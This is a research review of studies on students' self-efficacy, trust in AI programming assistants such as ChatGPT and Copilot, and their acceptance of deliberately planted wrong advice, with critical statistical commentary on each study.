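A meta-analysis can make up for the small samples of individual experiments, but the two most relevant to self-efficacy disagree. Ren, Stephens and Lee (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Learners' Self-Efficacy*, pooled 23 studies across academic subjects and found an average effect of *g* = 0.76 (95% interval 0.47 to 1.05). Deng and colleagues reviewed 69 articles on experiments with ChatGPT and found no significant effect on self-efficacy, although ChatGPT improved academic performance and motivation.

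Ren and colleagues pooled studies from 2005 onwards that covered robots, tutoring systems and other kinds of AI, while Deng and colleagues pooled only studies of ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues have doubts about many of the performance gains, because some tests may have measured the quality of ChatGPT's output instead of what students had learned. They recommend supervised tests, which would also give students a sounder basis for judging their own ability.

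The effects behind the average of 0.76 varied widely. Of the 23 effects, 16 were significantly positive, two were significantly negative and five were not significant. About 90% of the variation was beyond what chance would explain. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.2, so the average is of little use for predicting what will happen in any particular course.

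Ren and colleagues found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies, which doesn't support the idea that students simply need more time. The effect did differ by subject. It was large in the natural sciences (1.31) and not significant in engineering (*p* = .894). They note that the engineering result doesn't fit the gain Yilmaz and Karaoglan Yilmaz found in programming, and suggest that when AI gives direct answers, engineering students may lose the practical experience that builds self-efficacy. That is possible, but with 23 studies across five subject areas, there are only a few in each, and "engineering" can cover very different courses.

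Large gains also appear in medical and nursing education. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools seven randomised trials of learning aids built on language models, with 609 participants, and reports an effect of 0.91 on self-efficacy or confidence. It rates the certainty of that evidence as very low. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines results on productivity and exam performance, but not on self-efficacy.

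## Surveys of trust in AI assistants

Researchers in five countries have measured students' trust in AI assistants with the same six statements, which students rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues (2023) introduced the statements in *Trust in Generative AI among Students*, a survey of students in the USA and India.

| Statement, paraphrased | What it taps |
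|---|---|
| I trust what the system produces | Belief in the output |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | Comparison with a person |
| I understand how it behaves, so I know what it will do next time | Predictability |
| I believe its output even when I can't be sure that it is right | Belief without certainty |
| I personally prefer to use such systems for my tasks | Preference |
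| All in all, I trust the system I use | Overall trust |

### Where the statements came from

Amoozadeh and colleagues describe the six statements as adapted from a 19-item trust-in-automation questionnaire, with one statement for each of its dimensions. Those dimensions are a system's reliability, its predictability, its developers' intentions, people's familiarity with such systems, their general readiness to trust machines, and their trust in the system itself. The match is loose, since none of the statements is about developers, familiarity or a general readiness to trust. They fit better with an older questionnaire on trust in computer advice, published in 2000, whose five parts are reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One of its items, which compares the system's advice with a highly competent person's, is almost identical to one of the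 six statements.

Evidence that one questionnaire measures trust doesn't carry over to another. People gave an unreliable automated driving system lower scores on the trust-in-automation questionnaire than a reliable one, and in a driving simulator their scores predicted how much they relied on the system. Amoozadeh and colleagues piloted the six statements with teaching assistants to find unclear wording, but they report no factor analysis or Cronbach's alpha.

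A student may also agree with some of the statements and disagree with others. One who has learned that a chatbot always gets recursion wrong can predict its behaviour very well and not trust it at all. Another may prefer to use it because it is quick, but still check everything it writes. This makes an average of all six statements hard to interpret.

### Houston and Kanpur, 2023

About half of the 253 students in the survey were at the University of Houston and half at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. The Houston students came from CS2 and from an operating systems course that students usually take at least a year later. In Kanpur, the researchers emailed more than 6,000 students from all subjects during the summer break, and about 2% replied.

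Of the 253 respondents, 216 had used generative AI, and their average trust was close to neutral, at 3.07. Only 45 of these users agreed that they would believe output without being certain of it, while 103 disagreed. Just over half of those who answered the predictability item agreed with it. Amoozadeh and colleagues find this worrying because nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at its output. But a student who knows nothing about the underlying network can still learn from experience that a chatbot usually returns working code for a homework exercise.

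It is less clear how many students distrusted AI. The full paper gives 47% trusting, 36% neutral and 16% distrusting. *Towards Characterizing Trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence among Students* (Amoozadeh, Daniels and colleagues, 2023), a two-page report on what appear to be the same Houston students, gives 48% of users trusting, 35% distrusting and about 15% neutral. The full paper also includes the students from Kanpur, which might explain some difference, but the neutral and distrusting figures are so nearly reversed that the labels may be swapped in one of the papers.

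Students in Kanpur were more sceptical than those in Houston that the output was as good as a competent person's (2.64 against 3.02), yet they preferred using AI more strongly (3.34 against 3.07). Both differences were significant, which is another reason not to treat the six statements as measuring one thing.

In Houston, CS2 students trusted AI more than operating systems students did (3.23 against 2.95, *p* < .05). The two-page report also found that users with more years of programming experience trusted AI less (*r* = −.29), but this correlation disappeared when the data from both universities were combined. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a survey of 410 computing students at 23 institutions, similarly found that high-school students reported more trust, while students in higher education reported more worry and scepticism.

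Beginners may trust AI more because they can't yet spot its mistakes. Or both groups could have been judging it accurately, since an assistant in 2023 probably made fewer mistakes on CS2 exercises than on operating systems assignments. The survey can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not measure how often the assistant was right for either group.

### The same statements in Arabic

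Alkhamees, Alfageeh and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students*, translated the six statements for a survey at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan in autumn 2025. Only seven of the 202 students were in their first year. Average trust among the 198 who had used AI was 3.11. As in 2023, many students rejected the statement about belief without certainty, which had the lowest average (2.72). The statement about predictability had the highest (3.46).

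Female users at Houston trusted AI slightly more than male users. In Saudi Arabia, women trusted it much less than men (an average of 2.54 compared with 3.42), while in Kuwait and Jordan the difference was small. Alkhamees and colleagues suggest that the Saudi gap comes from teaching women and men in separate classes. That is possible, but with only one country that has separate classes and two that don't, many other differences between the countries could also explain it. The Saudi women also reported more trouble with English when using AI than the men did, and only 34% of them were confident of completing programming assignments alone, compared with 69% of the men.

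### Ten days with Copilot

These surveys all measured trust once, but Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, measured it three times among 71 students at the University of California, San Diego. The students were not novices. Most were in their third or fourth year, and all had passed a core software engineering course in which they built an application from scratch. They were taking an elective on working with large existing programs, and about half had never used GitHub Copilot.

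The students first rated the six statements, reworded to be about Copilot, near the start of an 80-minute lecture in spring 2025. The instructor then explained the basics of how language models produce text, demonstrated Copilot's features, and pointed out several cases where its code was wrong or poor. The students also tried a small task before rating the statements again.

For the next ten days, the students worked individually, using Copilot to modify IDLE, a simple code editor that comes with Python and has about 23,500 lines of code. They had to add a menu option that takes the user from a function call to the function's definition. The solution needs only about 30 new lines, but the students had to work out where to put them. They rated the statements a third time after handing in the project.

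| Statement, in short | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| As good as a competent person | 2.73 | 2.86 | **3.14** |
| Know what it will do | 2.59 | **3.58** | 3.83 |
| Believe without certainty | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Prefer to use it | 2.38 | **2.89** | 2.99 |
| Overall trust | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

After the lecture, students felt significantly better able to predict Copilot's behavior and were significantly less averse to using it. After the project, they rated its output significantly closer to a competent person's. Overall trust rose slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 after the lecture and to 3.15 after the project, but neither increase was significant.

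Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average, but the size of the increase depends on which statements are counted as trust. The average of all six rose by 0.45, more than twice the rise in the overall item, and nearly half of the 0.45 came from predictability. Students had just heard an explanation of how Copilot works, so their higher scores on understanding its behaviour may reflect a clear lecture and be weak evidence of whether they would depend on the tool.

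The researchers also asked students directly whether their trust had changed, once about the lecture and once about the project.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| During the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Overall trust rose slightly during the project, but students were split, with 28 trusting Copilot more and 26 trusting it less. Of the 35 whose trust had risen in the lecture, 14 lost some trust during the project. The shift in answers between lecture and project was significant (*p* = .03), although the test is designed for two separate groups and these were the same students.

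Students gave opposite accounts of Copilot after using it on the same task. Among those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of the class, including some whose trust had risen, wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, meaning that they had to do the part of the work that it could not. One student repeatedly asked Copilot which file controlled the menu and in the end had to "go and find it myself".

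It is hard to know what novices would have done in this project. These students could tell when Copilot had picked the wrong file, and most of their reasons for losing trust depended on noticing such failures, which a first-year student might have missed. In CS1, exercises are short and assistants seldom fail, so a student may never have an experience that lowers her trust.

The study had no comparison group, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an instructor who introduces a tool in class may seem to endorse it. Repeated questions about trust may also have made students think about it more.

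### Usefulness, dependency and intention to use

Other researchers have surveyed beginners with their own questionnaires, relating trust to students' other opinions of AI. In *Trust, Usefulness, and Dependency on AI in Programming*, Hernandez, Canlas and colleagues (2025) surveyed 508 first-year students in the Philippines in late 2024. They sorted the students into four profiles using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar respondents into groups. The group that used AI tools most, averaging 48.5 hours a week, rated them lowest for trust (2.95) and usefulness. Hernandez and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that the tools did not meet these students' expectations.

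The paper does not give the size of each group, but its average ranks and ages fit groups of 450, 42, 12 and 4 students. The paradox would then be based on four people, who reported more weekly hours than a full-time job. The profiles also seem to group students almost entirely by weekly hours. Hours ranged from 1 to 50 and ratings only from 1 to 5, so unless the researchers put them on a common scale, differences in hours would have far outweighed differences in trust.

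Dependency did not differ significantly between the profiles (*p* = .348), which is weak evidence of similarity because one group is so small. The researchers describe dependency as low, but its two items averaged 3.15 and 3.16, just below the trust items, which ranged from 3.17 to 3.33. The trust scale includes one statement about relying on AI for tasks students might struggle with alone and another about planning to use it more. Students who depend on AI would naturally agree with both, even if they doubted its accuracy.

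In *Assessing novice programmers' perception of ChatGPT*, Miranda and Yambao (2025) asked 413 first-year students in the Philippines what benefits they expected from ChatGPT, whether its rewards outweighed its risks, what role it had in their decisions, and whether they intended to use it. Miranda and Yambao did not measure trust, although they mention it when explaining their results. Half of the students rarely used ChatGPT for programming.

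Miranda and Yambao fitted a path model, a diagram in which arrows link sets of answers and a number on each arrow gives the strength of the link. In the model, arrows ran from expected benefits (.533) and a favourable view of the risks (.247) to better decision-making, and from decision-making to intention to use (.662). "Better decision-making" means that students said ChatGPT helped them decide, since nobody observed their decisions. Only one arrow leads to intention, so .662 is the correlation between the two scales and would be the same if the arrow were reversed. Students' answers on decisions and intentions were also hard to tell apart, scoring .864 on an index where 1 means that two scales are indistinguishable. The usual limit is .85, but the researchers chose .90.

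A third survey, *Human–AI Collaboration in Programming Education* (2026), covered 248 students in Jordan in spring 2025, only 25 of them in their first year. Students who trusted AI more also tended to rate themselves as more productive (rank correlation .611), though feeling productive is not the same as saving time. In a regression, students' ratings of how much AI helped them learn were the strongest predictor of self-rated productivity (standardised coefficient .543), and trust was a weaker predictor (.240). Trust may help students get more out of AI, but feeling productive with it may also lead them to trust it.

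### Why the answers correlate

The Jordanian survey offers a clue about how students answer such questionnaires. One of its five productivity items was a statement that AI tools sometimes distract students or slow them down. Cronbach's alpha was .832 with this item scored as written and .658 with it reversed. Reversing the scores should have raised alpha, because students who feel that AI makes them faster should tend to disagree with the item. The figures imply a correlation of about +.28 between agreement with this item and agreement that AI makes coding more productive.

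Some students may have experienced both effects. But some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts in front of them, and this habit alone can make unrelated attitudes appear linked. Suppose that trust and confidence have nothing to do with each other in a class, and that each varies between students with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. If the habit of agreeing adds a variance of 0.5 to both scores, then

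*r* = 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = .33

In the two-page Houston report, students' trust in AI assistants had a correlation of .32 with their confidence in programming on their own. The two attitudes could really be linked, but a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements could produce a correlation of the same size. The Jordanian researchers dropped the negative item from their productivity score because it did not fit with the others. This left only positive statements, which made the tendency to agree harder to detect.

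Differences between groups can also produce a correlation. In a Saudi study, Alkhamees and colleagues found a correlation of .68 between trust in AI and confidence in programming, and they suggest that trusting AI may boost confidence. But men scored higher than women on both. If the gap in confidence was as large as the gap in trust, relative to the spread of scores, these gaps would produce a correlation of about .22 even if trust and confidence were unrelated within each gender. Something else must explain the rest, such as a general enthusiasm for computing that raises both.

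To find out whether trust affects confidence, researchers would have to change students' trust and see whether their confidence changes too. For example, they could show some students an assistant's mistakes before all the students rate their own ability. Measuring trust and confidence on different days would also help, because a passing mood couldn't then affect both.

### Trust compared with what?

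Even a perfectly reliable trust score would not show whether the assistant deserved that trust. Assistants improved greatly while the surveys were being conducted, and none of the researchers say which version of a model students had in mind.

| Survey | When students answered | What they rated |
|---|---|---|
| Amoozadeh and colleagues | 2023 | Generative AI in general |
| Miranda and Yambao | By May 2024 | ChatGPT |
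| Hernandez and colleagues | October–November 2024 | AI tools in general |
| Shah and colleagues | Spring 2025 | GitHub Copilot |
| *Human–AI Collaboration in Programming Education* | Spring 2025 | AI coding assistants, mostly ChatGPT |
| Alkhamees and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | AI tools, mostly ChatGPT and DeepSeek |

ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered about 70% of questions from undergraduate computing courses in a test cited by Alkhamees and colleagues. Models in late 2025 were far more accurate, but average trust on the six statements was 3.07 in 2023 and 3.11 in autumn 2025. The students were in different countries, so the comparison over time is imperfect, but the difference would probably be larger if trust closely followed accuracy. As the tools improved, students may have used them for harder tasks or come to expect more of them.

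Alkhamees and colleagues describe their students' caution as "healthy skepticism", but whether it is healthy depends on the assistant and the task. For example, a trust rating of 3 may be too high for a student who used GPT-3.5 for an operating systems assignment and got wrong answers half the time, but too low for one who uses a current assistant for CS1 exercises and almost never gets a wrong answer.

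The six statements don't mention a task, although students' preferences depend on the task. Alkhamees and colleagues asked their students to rank six sources of code for two imaginary programming contests. For a fairly simple problem, AI tools came second, behind the students' own code. For a demanding health application, code by an expert developer moved ahead of AI. A more informative question would name the task and ask for a number, such as how many of an assistant's answers to ten CS1 exercises a student expects to be right. Researchers could then compare the student's estimate with the number the assistant gets right.

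## Tests of whether students accept wrong advice

Surveys of trust don't measure whether students act on wrong advice. To test that, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, which is easiest if they write it themselves.

### Fourteen problems and six planted errors

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems and a chatbot that was wrong on six of them. The problems covered loops, conditionals, data structures and basic algorithms, and came in random order. The students were in computing-related courses and got extra credit for taking part. All had used Python before, so they were not complete beginners.

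The researchers scripted the chatbot's recommendation for each problem. Eight recommendations were right, and the other six contained either a logical error, such as a wrong loop condition, or a syntax mistake, such as a missing parenthesis. Students could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered live.

Beforehand, students filled in six short questionnaires with 7-point items. The programming self-efficacy questionnaire had three items, about programming independently, learning new languages and recognising when their own code needs improvement. The others covered programming knowledge, AI knowledge, general trust in AI, worries about trusting it, and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Afterwards, students rated their trust in this particular chatbot, their satisfaction with it, their over-reliance on it and how they had made their decisions.

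Over-reliance was the share of the six wrong recommendations that a student followed, and under-reliance was the share of the eight right ones that she rejected. Appropriate reliance was the share of all 14 that she handled correctly. The table gives the main correlations. A dash means the researchers reported no significant correlation.

| Questionnaire | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
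|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the task* | | | |
| Programming self-efficacy | .333 | – | −.308 |
| Programming knowledge | .370 | – | −.439 |
| Need for cognition | .371 | – | −.312 |
| *After the task* | | | |
| Trust in the chatbot | −.303 | .441 | – |
| Satisfaction | −.292 | .348 | – |
| Own rating of over-reliance | – | .355 | – |

None of the six questionnaires that students answered beforehand predicted over-reliance, including the one on general trust in AI.

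Pitts and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that students are partly aware of relying too much. But the items cover habits, such as accepting suggestions without understanding them. A student can be aware that she accepted every answer without realizing that six were wrong.

### Did confidence help students spot errors?

Pitts and colleagues describe confident, knowledgeable students as able to accept good advice and reject bad advice. The table clearly supports only the first half of that. Confident students turned down less of the right advice, but they did not follow significantly less of the wrong advice. Appropriate reliance mixes the two:

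appropriate reliance = 1 − (8 × under-reliance + 6 × over-reliance) / 14

A student can therefore raise her score just by accepting more right answers, and the correlation of .333 may come mostly from students who did that. Spotting errors may also have contributed. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link between self-efficacy and spotting errors. If under-reliance and over-reliance varied as much among these students as in a later, larger study, accepting right advice would explain only about two-fifths of the .333 correlation, and the unreported correlation between self-efficacy and over-reliance would be around −.20.

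The .333 is itself imprecise. The usual way to get an interval is to transform the correlation so that its margin of error depends only on the number of people, add and subtract the margin, and transform back:

tanh(artanh(.333) ± 1.96 / √(50 − 3)) ≈ .06 to .56

The true link could be close to zero or quite strong. The researchers also tested 30 correlations, pairing each of ten questionnaires with each of three reliance scores. Chance alone would make one or two of these significant at the .05 level, and the researchers report 12, so they are unlikely to all be noise. But the 12 are not independent findings, because the reliance scores overlap and students who feel confident also tend to say that they know a lot. Only the correlations of trust with over-reliance and of programming knowledge with under-reliance pass the corrected threshold of .0017 (.05/30).

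A larger study did not reproduce the link with self-efficacy. Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, repeated the experiment with 432 undergraduates at the University of Florida, again with eight right and six wrong recommendations. The correlation between self-efficacy and appropriate reliance was .02, with an interval from about −.07 to .11. Programming knowledge and need for cognition were not significantly correlated with appropriate reliance either.

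In the follow-up, students accepted the six wrong recommendations 86% of the time and rejected the eight right ones only 2% of the time. Appropriate reliance averaged 61.8%, compared with the 57.1% (8/14) a student would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Because students so rarely rejected right advice, their confidence could have little effect on under-reliance.

That 86% may overstate how much harm the advice did. Pitts and colleagues did not record students' own answers before showing the advice, so someone who misread a loop in the same way as the script would count as over-reliant. A comparison group without advice would show how common such mistakes are. The experiment on tutoring decisions in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had such a group, and on questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes than people who did. Wrong advice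 probably misled many of the Florida students too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### A false-confidence loop, or errors that nobody noticed?

The strongest correlation in the first study was between over-reliance and trust in the chatbot afterwards. Pitts and colleagues see this as evidence of a potential "false-confidence loop". In their account, good early experiences make a student trust the chatbot, so she checks its next suggestion less carefully. Accepting the suggestion leaves her more satisfied, which strengthens her trust and makes her check even less.

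A simpler explanation is that students who caught the errors lowered their trust, while students who missed them had no reason to. Suppose every student starts with a trust rating of 6 out of 7 and takes off half a point for each error she notices, and that trust has no effect on how carefully anyone checks. A student who notices nothing accepts all six wrong answers and finishes at 6, while a student who notices four accepts two and finishes at 4. Over-reliance and final trust would then correlate perfectly without any loop.

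The order of events favours this explanation. Students rated their trust in the chatbot after accepting or rejecting its advice, and their general trust in AI beforehand did not predict over-reliance. As Pitts and colleagues describe the procedure, students weren't told whether their answers were right, so those who missed an error would not have found out. In the follow-up, trust averaged 5.01 out of 7 at the end, although the chatbot had been wrong 43% of the time.

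Research on other kinds of advice also suggests that people need to see errors before they distrust a system. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026), a plan for a programming experiment, cites work by Berger and colleagues in which people became averse to algorithms only after feedback that the advice had been bad. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults each result from an AI tool that drew diagrams. The adults then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Those who had seen one failure in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five in ten bid 21 cents.

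In the larger Florida study, the link between high trust and poor reliance was strongest among students who said they knew a lot about AI. Either account could explain this. Pitts and colleagues suggest that such knowledge helps less once a student trusts the system, but knowledgeable students may also have lowered their ratings of the chatbot more when they caught an error.

None of this rules out a loop, which the researchers could look for in their existing data. Because the problems came in random order, some students got several right recommendations before the first wrong one. If early success makes students less careful, those students should have accepted the first wrong recommendation more often than students whose very first recommendation was wrong. The simpler explanation predicts no such difference. In a new experiment, the researchers could also tell half of the students the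 correct answer after each problem. If final trust then fell sharply in that half, trust in the original studies would have been high mostly because nobody had pointed out the errors.

### Trust and compliance with Copilot

Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026), in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, measured trust before and after students worked with an assistant. They wanted to test a cycle based on Lee and See's theory, in which trust leads people to accept advice, accepting it affects their performance, and their performance changes their trust.

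The 27 participants were novices. Seventeen were CS1 students at the University of Virginia in spring 2023, the same students whose confidence rose slightly as they got used to Copilot. The other ten were in a second-semester introductory course at Virginia State University a year later and had a newer version of Copilot with a chat window. Only three of the 27 had used an AI tool made for coding.

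Each student had two 20-minute blocks with Copilot and two without, but this analysis covers only the blocks with Copilot. Each block had up to eight short Python tasks, and a student's program had to pass all the tests for one task before the student could move on to the next. The top two scorers at each university won a bonus. Students saw only the mistakes that Copilot made by itself, because nobody planted any errors.

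Before and after each block, students rated Copilot from 0 to 10 on five items adapted from a scale that Bonnie Muir developed for industrial automation. On the first four, they rated how confident they were that Copilot would help them solve problems, behave predictably, help them avoid bugs, and help with future programming. On the fifth, they rated how trustworthy it was overall. The trust score was a weighted average of the first four items, which had a Cronbach's alpha of .87. The score was also stable, with a correlation of .93 between the end of the first Copilot block and the start of the second.

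Software measured compliance by counting each time a student accepted code with a built-in feature, such as pressing tab to take a suggestion or clicking a button to insert code from the chat. It missed code that students retyped or copied by hand. Students accepted code about 19 times per block on average, with a range from 1 to 69. In half of the blocks, students finished two or fewer tasks.

| Link | Estimate | 95% interval |
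|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of trust beforehand → number of acceptances | −1% | −10% to +8% |
| Each extra acceptance → tasks finished | +2% | +1% to +3% |
| Each extra task finished → trust afterwards | +0.17 points | 0.07 to 0.26 |

Students' trust beforehand did not predict how often they accepted code. Gardella and colleagues rightly call this inconclusive, because the interval for a three-point difference in trust runs from about a quarter fewer acceptances to a quarter more. They also point out that accepting a suggestion carried very little risk, since students could run the tests and undo it. A student who thought Copilot was usually wrong could still accept a suggestion to see what happened.

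The second link is significant but hard to interpret. Gardella and colleagues suggest that students who used Copilot more benefited from it, and warn that novices can lose out by using AI too little. But the count of accepted suggestions covers the whole block, and a student who finishes five tasks gets a sixth, with new suggestions to accept. Finishing more tasks would therefore raise the number of acceptances even if accepting code didn't help. Acceptances per task, or on the first task only, would be a fairer measure.

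The third link is the clearest. Trust fell by 0.46 points after a block in which a student finished nothing, and each finished task added 0.17, so a student had to finish about three tasks for trust to hold steady. The paper describes the effect of each task as less than 1% of the scale's range, but 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 1.7%, which is still small. A student who finished all eight tasks would gain about 0.9 points.

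### What the two studies agree on

In both studies, students' trust before the session did not predict what they accepted, but their trust afterwards was related to how the session had gone. In Lee and See's theory, trust affects reliance and experience affects trust, but these studies found evidence only of the second effect. Trust surveys therefore need careful interpretation, since a student's rating may mostly reflect how her last few sessions went and do little to predict whether she will check the next answer.

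In Virginia, students who finished more tasks trusted Copilot more, but in Florida, students who trusted the chatbot more got fewer answers right (*r* = −.38 in the follow-up). Feedback can explain this apparent conflict. The Virginia students had tests that showed whether their code worked, so they could base their trust on their actual results. The Florida students had no such tests, so one who had accepted six wrong answers could easily believe that the session had gone very well.

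The agreement is limited because the studies measured different behaviour. Gardella and colleagues counted acceptances without separating right suggestions from wrong ones, so they did not measure over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong output. Pitts and colleagues asked beforehand about trust in AI in general, which may be a poorer predictor than trust in the particular chatbot.

### Planted errors and real ones

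A beginner would get far fewer than six wrong answers out of 14 from a current assistant on similar exercises. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, pasted programming tests from a first-year Java course into five assistants and graded the first answers like student work. Of the 30 programs, 18 got full marks and another ten got at least 15 points out of 16. The other two did not compile because one had a misplaced quotation mark and the other lacked an import statement. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports that models were close to perfect on Python course assignments at every difficulty level.

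Both faulty Java programs would have produced an error message when a student tried to run them. The assistants made subtler mistakes on exam questions about concepts, where they scored between 89% and 94%. For example, all five wrongly stated that a Java interface (a list of methods that a class promises to provide) cannot contain constants. A beginner who gets a wrong explanation of interfaces sees no error message. In this respect, the Florida experiments are more realistic than one would expect from their error rate, because students had to judge an explanation by reasoning about it. But the question in the follow-up was what a short piece of code would print, and a student at her own computer could find that out by running the code.

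Larger projects bring other kinds of errors. Cassee and colleagues interviewed a student who had trouble with Docker, a tool that packages software with everything it needs to run. The student's team couldn't give the AI all the relevant information, the AI's answers got worse, and the team ended up with "a much bigger problem than what we started with". When the researchers asked whether students checked the AI's answers while stuck, one student said that a first step had been to switch to a different AI model because time was short.

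A much larger classroom study suggests that beginners can often repair wrong code once they know it is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 CS1 students at the University of Auckland who described C programs in English for GPT-4o-mini to write. Whenever the model's code was correct, the software tried to replace it with a version that had a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far. When the first code students received had such a bug, about two-thirds edited it themselves, and 92% of those got it working before asking the AI again.

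These students were warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, had tests that showed when the code failed, and needed working programs to get credit. In Florida, students had to notice the errors without such tests, and they accepted most of them. The tasks and students were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that students may find it harder to notice an error than to fix it.

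### What rarer errors might do to checking

If an assistant is rarely wrong, checking its answers is rarely worthwhile in the short term. If each check takes two minutes and always works, a student finds an error about every five minutes of checking when six of 14 answers are wrong, but only every 100 minutes when one in 50 is wrong. Pădurean and colleagues give this as a reason for planting bugs, since students have little incentive to read the code when models usually solve CS1 tasks.

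Research on older kinds of automation has found a similar pattern. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises work in which operators checked a system less as its failure rate dropped, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes operators missing a larger share of failures when automation became more reliable. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. These results may not fully apply to students, because a student who asks for a function can test it at once, while an operator watches a control panel for hours.

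Students could thus accept a larger share of wrong answers and still end up with fewer of them:

wrong answers accepted per 100 = 100 × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted

In the Florida follow-up, this comes to 100 × .43 × .86, or about 37. With an error rate of 2%, a student who never checks anything accepts two. Her over-reliance score would be 100%, worse than the Florida average, although she would hand in far less wrong work. (She might also learn very little, which is a separate problem.)

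Planted errors can still show whether students can recognise a wrong answer, but not how often they would look for errors they don't expect. To measure that, researchers could give some students one wrong answer in 50 and others six in 14, then end both sessions with the same wrong recommendation. This would take far more students or much longer sessions, because each student in the first group would provide little data on errors.

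Making students more suspicious in general could also lead them to reject good advice. In an online programming experiment, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*) found that people who knew more about AI took less of its advice, especially bad advice but also good advice. If 2% of an assistant's answers were wrong, a student who rejected all of those and just 5% of the right ones would reject about five right answers for every two wrong ones.

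## Confidence compared with what students can do unaided

Most experiments on confidence did not test what students could do unaided, and the studies with planted errors tested only whether students accepted wrong advice. Yong and colleagues measured confidence and unaided understanding in the same students.

### Three kinds of help for the same twelve students

The 12 students were taking CS2 at the University of Victoria, so they were past the novice stage. Each attended three sessions of about 90 minutes, on counting sort (which sorts by tallying), AVL trees (which rebalance themselves to keep searches fast) and shortest paths through a network. In each session, a student watched a recorded lecture, tried to program the algorithm in Java with one kind of help, and then took a quiz without help.

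Students got help from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (running a GPT-4-class model), a human tutor, or VisuAlgo, a website that animates algorithms step by step. Every student had each kind of help once, in varying order, except one who missed the tutor session. The quiz had five two-point questions, which asked students to trace the algorithm, adapt it, work out its running time, describe unusual cases and compare it with one they already knew. Students rated their self-efficacy before the lecture and again right after the quiz, which they took unaided.

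| Kind of help | Average rise in self-efficacy (out of 133) | Average quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Algorithm visualisation | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Human tutor | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Yong and colleagues find it alarming that the chatbot raised confidence more than the tutor did but led to the lowest quiz scores. The evidence for the low scores is fairly good. They estimate a 97.3% probability that students learn less with the chatbot than with the tutor, and a 96.1% probability that they learn less with the chatbot than with the visualisation. The gap between chatbot and tutor was 1.1 points, or about half a question, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 2.3.

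The evidence on confidence is weaker, with an 81.8% probability that the chatbot raised it more than the tutor did. The difference is also small, at about 2.2 points on a scale with a maximum of 133. That maximum fits 19 items with seven options each, which would make the difference roughly a tenth of a point per item. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that the chatbot led to both more confidence and less learning than the tutor is .818 × .973, or about 80%.

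The rises are hard to interpret because the questionnaire had five answer options before a session and seven after it. That change alone could add one point per item, or 19 in total, which is more than any average rise in the table. The comparison between the three kinds of help is more reliable, because the options changed in the same way for all of them.

### Did the most confident students learn the least?

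Yong and colleagues tested whether students who gained more confidence did worse on the quiz, which averages can't show. With the chatbot, they found no reliable link. A ten-point larger rise in confidence went with a quiz score about 1.2 points lower (interval 2.6 lower to 0.4 higher). With the visualisation, the same rise went with a score about two points higher (interval 0.2 to 4.1 higher). This could mean that students judge their progress better when they do most of the thinking themselves. It could also be chance, since the researchers tested 15 such links in a group of 12.

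Students who consulted the chatbot more gained less confidence, by about 2.5 points per exchange. Yong and colleagues suggest that students saw these exchanges less as their own work, as Bandura's theory would predict. But one student accounted for eight of the 28 exchanges. That student couldn't find an error, eventually asked the chatbot to write a whole function, and said "I'm doing no learning". A student who is stuck is likely to ask more questions and gain less confidence, even if the chatbot doesn't affect confidence.

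It is also unclear why the chatbot would have lowered quiz scores, since students used it so little. They consulted it just over twice per session on average, 11 of the 28 exchanges were about Java syntax, and three students never used it. The tutor had 57 exchanges with one fewer student. In 12 of these, students checked whether they had understood something correctly, which nobody did with the chatbot. The tutor was also the researcher who had recorded the lectures, and could redirect a student who asked the wrong question. These differences may explain why students scored higher with the tutor than with the chatbot, but not why they also scored higher with the visualisation. The study had no sessions without help, so it can't show whether students did worse with the chatbot than they would have done alone.

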